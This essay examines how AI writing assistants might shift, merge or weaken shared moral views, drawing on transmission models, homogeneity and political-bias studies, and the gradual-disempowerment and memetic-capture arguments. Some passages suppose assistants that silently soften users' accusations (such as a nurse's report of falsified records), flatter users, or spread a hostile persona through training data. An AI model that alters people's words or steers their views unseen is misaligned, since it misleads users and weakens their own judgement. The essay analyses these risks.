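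People also don't use assistants at random. Suppose half of a population lets an AI produce 40% of its retellings, the other half never uses one, and the two halves rarely talk to each other. The overall share is still 20%, but with a pull of 40%, the first half settles at 0.44 while the second stays at 0.80. The average, 0.62, has moved less than it would if everyone used the assistant equally, but the two halves used to agree and now don't.

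People can also refuse what an assistant gives them. If they discard half of its changes at random and keep the earlier version, its effective pull falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the account settles at 0.63. This reduces the shift by only a third. Selective rejection protects the account much more. If Teresa's family accepts no version below 0.65, the account can't settle below that point however often they use the assistant. Wang and Koch cite long-standing evidence that people accept views within a certain range of their own and reject those beyond it. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, regular turns by an algorithm had a smaller but still lasting effect when people were biased against its solutions.

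People may have hardly any leaning on some questions. If p is zero, the account ends at a, however weak the AI's pull is. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give a simulated example in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Twenty artificial agents discussed a fictional policy, with one AI model putting their beliefs into words and interpreting what they heard. The agents started with an average support of 0.50 and believed almost anything they were told. With GPT-5.4 they converged on 0.50. With the other two models, small misreadings in one direction accumulated, and the agents converged on 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. Stubborn agents largely kept their positions.

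These agents were not people, but the result suggests that an assistant's leaning would matter most where the existing pull on people's views is weak. Few people have settled views on whether it is rude to send a condolence letter that an assistant wrote, so even a weak leaning could have a large effect there. It would probably have less effect on a family that has argued about duty for generations, which has a strong pull of its own.

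Chains in which each person learns from only one other person also leave out conformity. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated learners who chose between two versions of a language after hearing three examples. Their prior gave the first version a 60% chance. When each learner's examples all came from one person, 60% of the population ended up using that version. When the examples could come from different people, about 98% did if at least 45% used it at the start. Otherwise, the other version took over.

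Adding an AI to this population can produce a sudden change. Suppose 98% of people use the first version, and an AI that always uses the second supplies some of the examples that learners hear. By Smith's equations, the first version falls to about 92% if the AI supplies 5% of the examples, but to about 2% if it supplies 10%. Where people tend to follow the majority, small early shifts in moral opinion would be a poor guide to what would happen if AI supplied more of the examples.

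AIs that talk mainly to one another may not follow the formula. The formula assumes that every new version lies between the one received and the one the teller favours. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of language models violate this assumption because each model has its own drift. When 10% of the agents in a group refused to change their opinion, the group's average hardly moved towards them, but agreement became rarer. In groups built from one small model, the share of runs ending in consensus fell from 91% to 17%.

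The most consequential assumption is that people's own attractor, h, stays fixed. According to *Model 16*, a tutorial on iterated learning, priors can be innate or come from culture. If they come from culture, hearing altered accounts for long enough could change them. Suppose h moves 1% of the way towards the current account with each retelling. With a 20% share and a 40% pull, h would be halfway to the AI's attractor after roughly 150 retellings and would eventually reach it, because nothing in the chain would still be pulling towards 0.8.

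This doesn't happen if the leaning is partly fixed. If half of h is innate and the other half follows the accounts in circulation, the account settles at 0.47. Lyu and colleagues still found effects two weeks after a conversation, which suggests that some moral leanings can move, but two weeks is far too short to show how much of them is fixed. The AI's attractor may also move, since developers could train new versions on what users have come to think.

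## Would moral attractors shift, merge or weaken, and would that be bad?

If developers train new assistants on what users have come to think, the assistants and the users will both keep changing, and a society's moral ideas could settle somewhere that neither favoured at first. An attractor might shift, so that people who retell the story of a missed funeral tend to emphasise hurt feelings instead of neglected duty. The attractors of different groups might merge, so that families in Italy and Canada come to describe the missed funeral in the same terms. Or an attractor might weaken, so that people's accounts vary widely and no common version forms. Researchers have studied merging the most.

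### Similar answers from different assistants

People use assistants from several companies, so moral ideas would merge most readily if those assistants gave similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, took 100 real user requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto, and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings. For each pair of models, answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Models from DeepSeek and OpenAI even used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

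Two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study passed that level two to three times as often, so shared topics don't explain all of the similarity. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Many people might make the same comparison, but neither team collected answers from people.

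Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Users could therefore reduce the similarity by asking for variety, but someone who wants a clearer letter has little reason to do so.

Mottos and metaphors reveal little about moral judgement. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested, in several languages, whether models judged acts permissible. In English, Russian and Chinese, models were more likely to permit an act if its description used words about care and fairness, and less likely if it used words about loyalty, authority or purity. These languages belong to very different cultures, so the models were probably not reproducing each community's values. However, a second analysis, using a moral foundations questionnaire, found little evidence that the models' values had the same structure in every language. Across languages, the models may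 be more consistent in how they react to wording than in which principles they endorse.

Similar assistants will merge people's attractors only if people adopt what the assistants have in common. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical account of how AI-written language enters social life, cites an experiment in which AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. It also cites evidence that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT appeared. Vocabulary can spread without changing anyone's morals, but a phrase like "setting boundaries" implies a view of what relatives owe each other.

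### Assistants and users that learn from each other

An assistant could make a population more uniform even if it had no leaning of its own. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people and one AI who are all estimating an unknown quantity. Each person gathers evidence privately and also consults the AI, which learns from what everyone believes. People treat its answer as independent evidence, although part of it is an echo of their own opinion. They therefore count that opinion twice, the AI learns the more confident version, and the cycle repeats. The echo grows if:

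(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product of all three is 0.25, so the echo fades and the group eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and each round trip multiplies the echoed confidence by four. New evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the echo soon outweighs it, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer that depends on what the earliest evidence happened to suggest.

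Qiu and colleagues point out that people give less weight to each member of a larger group, and that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends. Tiny weights may therefore not be enough, even though they would seem to be for a service with a billion users. The model also leaves out conversations between people, through which most moral ideas travel, and assumes that there is a true value to find. If a moral question has no true answer, the model still implies that people could agree with great confidence on a view that depends heavily on chance.

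Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process with 100 AI agents, who debated topics from a Reddit forum, such as whether a falling population would benefit the young. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that had read and summarised all their opinions. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics. This is weak evidence about people, because the same small model, GPT-4.1 nano, played every agent and the authority, and its own leanings may have caused the convergence. The agents also had no families or neighbours to moderate their views.

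The evidence from real conversations comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 chats that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over a year. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and kept those most related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged these concepts in a tree, from general themes to specific ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tended to be.

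Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. However, the trend in diversity turned downward on all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Because most other influences change gradually, Qiu and colleagues take a sudden turn as a hint that the new version caused it. They also followed the heaviest users individually and found lower diversity after updates on all six measures, although only two of the results were statistically significant.

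Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, since something else could have changed on the same dates. The measure also records only which concepts people mention, not what they think of them. If half the users began to condemn abortion and the other half to defend it, their messages would become less diverse by this measure while their moral views moved apart.

Such a loop doesn't require retraining. Liapis and Panagopoulos point out that people can pick up an assistant's wording, pass it to others and use it in later requests while the model stays the same. Retraining adds another risk for unusual views. In experiments they cite, models trained indiscriminately on AI-written text lost the rarest parts of the original data. Other researchers prevented this decline by keeping the human text and adding the AI text to it.

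### What could keep groups apart

Competition between assistants is the most obvious obstacle to merging, but it preserves the difference between two groups only if their assistants are at least as far apart as the groups themselves. Suppose two groups have attractors at 0.2 and 0.8, and each group's assistant draws the group's accounts halfway to the assistant's own attractor, as in the earlier mixed-chain example. The gap between the groups then becomes the average of their original gap and the gap between the assistants. It shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4 if the assistants are at 0.4 and 0.6, and grows to 0.7 if they are at 0.1 and 0.9.

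Current American models seem fairly similar politically. A study published by the Hoover Institution collected 180,126 judgements in which people compared models' answers to thirty political prompts. Nearly all the leading models seemed left-leaning, even to Democrats. A small change to a model's instructions reduced the slant, so companies could make their assistants more distinct. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that chatbots may split along ideological lines.

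Assistants may also agree on different positions in different countries. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six chatbots on issues in Sweden's 2026 election and found that their answers tended towards the positions of the Social Democrats, the largest party. If moral answers follow the same pattern, assistants might make Swedes' moral views more alike while leaving them distinct from those in the United States.

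People can also choose an assistant that suits them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) offered 293 Americans a choice between two fact-checking chatbots, one using left-leaning news outlets and the other right-leaning ones. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning chatbot, and among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) found similar sorting in 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on X. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of users who asked its rival Perplexity.

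But people may choose an assistant for its political reputation and get one with different politics. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans who rated models' answers to contentious political questions judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models available in late summer 2025. Republicans who turned to Grok that year may not have escaped the common leaning. An assistant can also influence people who don't share its politics. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, 412 people used both chatbots, and the chatbots' verdicts changed their trust in headlines largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics. People may resist more when the subject is a moral conviction rather than a news story.

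Personal settings could preserve differences better than competition does, because an assistant that adapts to each user doesn't draw users towards a common point. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reviews evidence that models describe public figures differently once they have a user's party affiliation, and cites research in which conversational search increased polarisation even though the model was meant to be neutral. Qiu and colleagues object that personal settings only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But in their formula, one user and one assistant reach the threshold only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, so at least one of them must give the other's belief more weight than its own evidence. A very flattering assistant might meet that condition.

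### When developers revise an assistant

Even if every group came to share one attractor, it could still move, because developers keep revising their assistants. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naser that traced changes in moral values across successive versions of 14 models. In *“Turning right”?*, researchers gave several versions of ChatGPT more than 3,000 political tests. All the versions scored as left-wing and libertarian, but the newer ones were further to the right.

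Users may not know that a model has been revised. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a company can replace the model behind a product name without involving its customers, and nothing in an earlier test result shows that it is out of date. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

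An average can also hide a change in whom an assistant favours. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared two releases of Grok on a scale where 5 was neutral. Their averages looked similar, at 5.10 and 4.72 with refusals counted as neutral, but the newer release, Grok 4.3, no longer adjusted its answers to suit liberal users and still did so for conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this, and they can't repeat the comparison because the company has withdrawn Grok 3.

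Nobody has measured how a change in a developer's principles affects the moral ideas of the people who use its assistant, but the mixed-chain model gives a rough idea of how quickly their accounts might shift. Suppose an assistant with an attractor at 0.3 has drawn accounts of Marco's absence from 0.8 down to 0.55, and new principles that give loyalty more weight then move the assistant's attractor to 0.5. The accounts would eventually settle at 0.65, with more than four fifths of that change happening within ten retellings. A later revision in the opposite direction would reverse the change just as quickly. An attractor would move a long way only if revisions kept pushing in the same direction, or if people's own leanings changed along with the accounts.

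People's own preferences also limit the shift. Guilbeault and colleagues describe transmission experiments in which a minority version of an idea beat the majority version when it suited people's minds better. A family's way of talking about duty might therefore survive even if most of the letters around it used an assistant's vocabulary.

Moral attractors would have moved somewhat even without AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos stress that researchers must separate the change machines cause from the change that would have happened anyway. If family duty appears less often in Italian letters ten years from now, smaller families or emigration could be the reason. Comparing similar communities that use assistants to different degrees would help, provided the communities were already changing at the same rate.

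### Ideas that no longer need people

In all of these cases, people still retell moral ideas, and their leanings still have some effect. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen if people became unnecessary to culture. Ideas and practices have always needed people to carry them. Those that helped the people who held them often spread, while those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it, which limited the harm a culture could do. The paper argues that AI is the first technology that could take over every role people play in culture, including creating ideas, choosing among them and passing them on. An idea could then last because AIs reproduce it easily, whatever its effect on people.

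The safeguard in this argument is selection among communities, which differs from the pull of an attractor. A sect that forbade all childbearing would die out even if everyone retold its doctrine perfectly. But both safeguards depend on people being part of the chain of transmission. As the share of transmission mediated by AI approaches 1, people's leanings lose their effect. The attractor then shifts if the AIs all lean the same way, or weakens if each drifts in its own direction and versions spread out.

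Kulveit and colleagues don't expect human culture to vanish quickly. They compare its possible future to the situation of Indigenous cultures in North America, which modern tools have made more expressive than ever in some ways, but which have little influence over the states around them. They also worry that AI could produce new harmful ideas faster than people learn to resist them. Societies have learned to recognise threats such as spam and online radicalisation, but slowly.

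Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of an idea passing through training data from one company's AI to another's. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, and people at AI companies now adjust their public models to suppress it.

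The argument rests on three premises: that harmful ideas were limited in the past because they depended on human hosts, that AIs will take over most of the making and spreading of culture, and that nothing else will then limit the harm. The third is the weakest, because AI companies need customers and permission from governments to operate, which gives them reasons to remove ideas that visibly injure people. Those pressures may protect people poorly against harms that are slow or pleasant, but they still make the companies depend on people, and the argument works only if that dependence can be ruled out. Kulveit and colleagues try to rule it out by arguing that AI will also weaken people's power over the economy and the state.

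Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, builds on their work and argues that cultural loss is especially dangerous because it is hard to notice. People notice when they lose a job or their vote stops counting. But culture shapes what people want, so if their values change, they may not feel that anything is missing. Sahoo defines memetic capture as a process in which AIs displace people from making, choosing, passing on and contesting ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can't recognise the displacement.

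The weak premise in this argument is that people can't notice the change. Every moral change, including those most people now welcome, alters the standards by which people later judge it. If a lack of complaint counted as a sign of capture, no society could show that it hadn't been captured. Sahoo partly avoids this problem by proposing an index of human influence, which would track how much of what people read, watch and discuss comes from other people and how diverse it is. Older generations can also notice a change that those living through it don't feel, as Teresa certainly would if her grandchildren had no word for what Marco did. Outsiders and written records can reveal such changes too.

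### Were cultures drifting already?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the safeguard had largely failed before chatbots existed. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay adapted only if there are many of them, badly adapted ones die out, and neither the cultures nor their surroundings change too fast. Three centuries ago, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures met these conditions, and war, famine and disease destroyed the badly adapted ones. They have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into what Hanson sees as a single global elite culture. Peace and wealth now keep failing cultures alive, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. He regards falling birth rates as the clearest symptom.

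Hanson thinks this drift is partly a return to human nature. Farming societies trained people to work hard, obey and stay faithful, and as the pressure to do so eases, people go back to habits closer to those of foragers. If he is right, human attractors help cause the drift by drawing people away from norms that helped societies last.

Hanson is undecided about whether AI would help with cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he suggests that a large population of humanlike digital minds would face strong selection because competition would push their wages down to subsistence. Their cultures might be more or less varied than ours. But if people tightly control these minds' values to keep them close to present human values, he thinks the drift will continue, and he considers this a drawback of AI safety efforts.

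*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with Hanson, is sympathetic to his case but considers his forecast of decline its weakest part. Hanson expects innovation to almost stop as the population shrinks. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson relies on, says the model's results are not a forecast, and Boyd and Richerson doubt that innovation depends so heavily on population. The essay also suggests that Hanson's reasoning may be circular, because he wants to save parts of modern culture from being replaced by better-adapted rivals but blames the drift on a wish to protect values from selection.

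Hanson's standard is survival, which is a poor measure of moral worth because a cruel society can outlast a just one. His account is still useful because it challenges the assumption that human morality was stable before AI. If many moral attractors were already moving or merging, AI could speed up a process that began long before it.

### Did human attractors protect morality or hold it back?

People who would regret the loss of human attractors can argue that morality should serve human needs. In their view, people's leanings reflect those needs, so people tend to change or drop moral ideas that ignore human needs. An assistant with different leanings would therefore weaken the connection between morality and those needs.

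The second step is the weakest. In Singh's theory, people keep whatever seems to serve their goals, and what seems to help one group may be terrible for another. Slavery persisted for thousands of years among people with ordinary human minds, and it served slave owners' needs. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh, adds that people also get their goals from culture, and that these goals change over time. If so, human attractors don't track a fixed set of needs, and an assistant could alter the goals as well as the norms that serve them. The argument is stronger for needs that hardly vary, such as safety, food and company, than for honour or family standing, which different societies have understood in very different ways.

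The opposing argument is that attractors have held morality back, so anything that loosens them might allow more progress. One of Singh's critics holds that his theory explains why cultures converge but not why they improve. The critic argues that the wider moral standing and milder punishments of recent centuries went beyond what the narrow interests of those in power required. They call such progress a "counter-attractor" dynamic and credit empathy, institutions and people's ability to override their first reactions by reflecting.

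This argument assumes that these changes were real improvements, that they went against people's leanings, and that AI would push in a similar direction. Hanson would dispute the first assumption, since he treats much activist-led change as drift. Most people would still judge that abolishing slavery was right even if it served no adaptive purpose, but they need a moral reason for that judgement, and the direction of history isn't one. The second assumption is also doubtful because empathy is itself a widespread human leaning, so abolition may have been one human attractor prevailing over another.

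The third assumption is the weakest. Abolitionists gave reasons that their opponents could answer, but when an assistant quietly replaces a word in a letter, nobody has reflected on the change. If an attractor weakens, moral views can move in any direction, including back towards cruelty. The case for progress is stronger when an assistant gives advice and sets out arguments that its user can examine than when it edits silently. The opinion changes that Hewitt and colleagues measured resembled those that follow organised public deliberation, which is some evidence that ordinary assistants can prompt people to think.

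Merging could do harm even if the shared attractor were a good one. Sahoo compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, as a buffer against failures that would otherwise spread everywhere. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research in which communities reached better answers when their members did not agree too soon. Both arguments rely on the assumption that people who think differently notice moral mistakes, as they do other mistakes. That seems plausible, since critics of slavery often came from dissenting religious groups. But diversity also includes societies that deny women an education, and women there may have good reason to welcome some merging.

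### Does AI carry human attractors with it?

One reply to all these worries is that assistants learned their morals from people. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know and want into a usable summary. Yu and colleagues cite research in which models' internal representations of right and wrong matched human perceptions, although nobody had explicitly taught the models morality. If human attractors shaped a model's training text, the model should reproduce them. AI might then even strengthen an attractor by pulling in the same direction as people do.

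The reply is right about what models learn from, but it assumes that a model that has learned human moral concepts will weigh them as people do. In Kirgis's comparison, models gave disloyalty low ratings, which suggests otherwise. Yu and colleagues also cite findings that models' answers vary less than people's, so a model could reproduce average human opinion well without reflecting how much people disagree.

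The second reply is that assistants do lean towards care and neutrality, but that this is an improvement. Sometimes it is. If a father writes to his daughter that she has disgraced the family by leaving a husband who beats her, an assistant that shifted the letter's focus to her safety would be correcting a serious moral error. If two brothers are quarrelling over their parents' furniture, a neutral rewrite may save their friendship without losing anything of value.

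The same leanings can do harm. A nurse might write that her manager falsified patients' records, and an assistant might change this to a concern about discrepancies. Her hospital would then have less reason to investigate. In Teresa's case, the softer letter would spare Marco's feelings, but he might never learn that his mother thinks he owed his grandmother something. Then he couldn't apologise or explain why he disagrees.

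Whether softening a text improves it depends on whether the original accusation was justified. An assistant that habitually softens harsh moral language, out of a general leaning towards care or neutrality, will soften both the father's letter and the nurse's complaint, regardless of whether their accusations are justified. This also affects people who aren't involved, because accusations are one way others learn that a norm exists. If assistants routinely removed them, the norm against shaming a battered wife's family and the norm against falsifying medical records would both be harder to learn from what people write.
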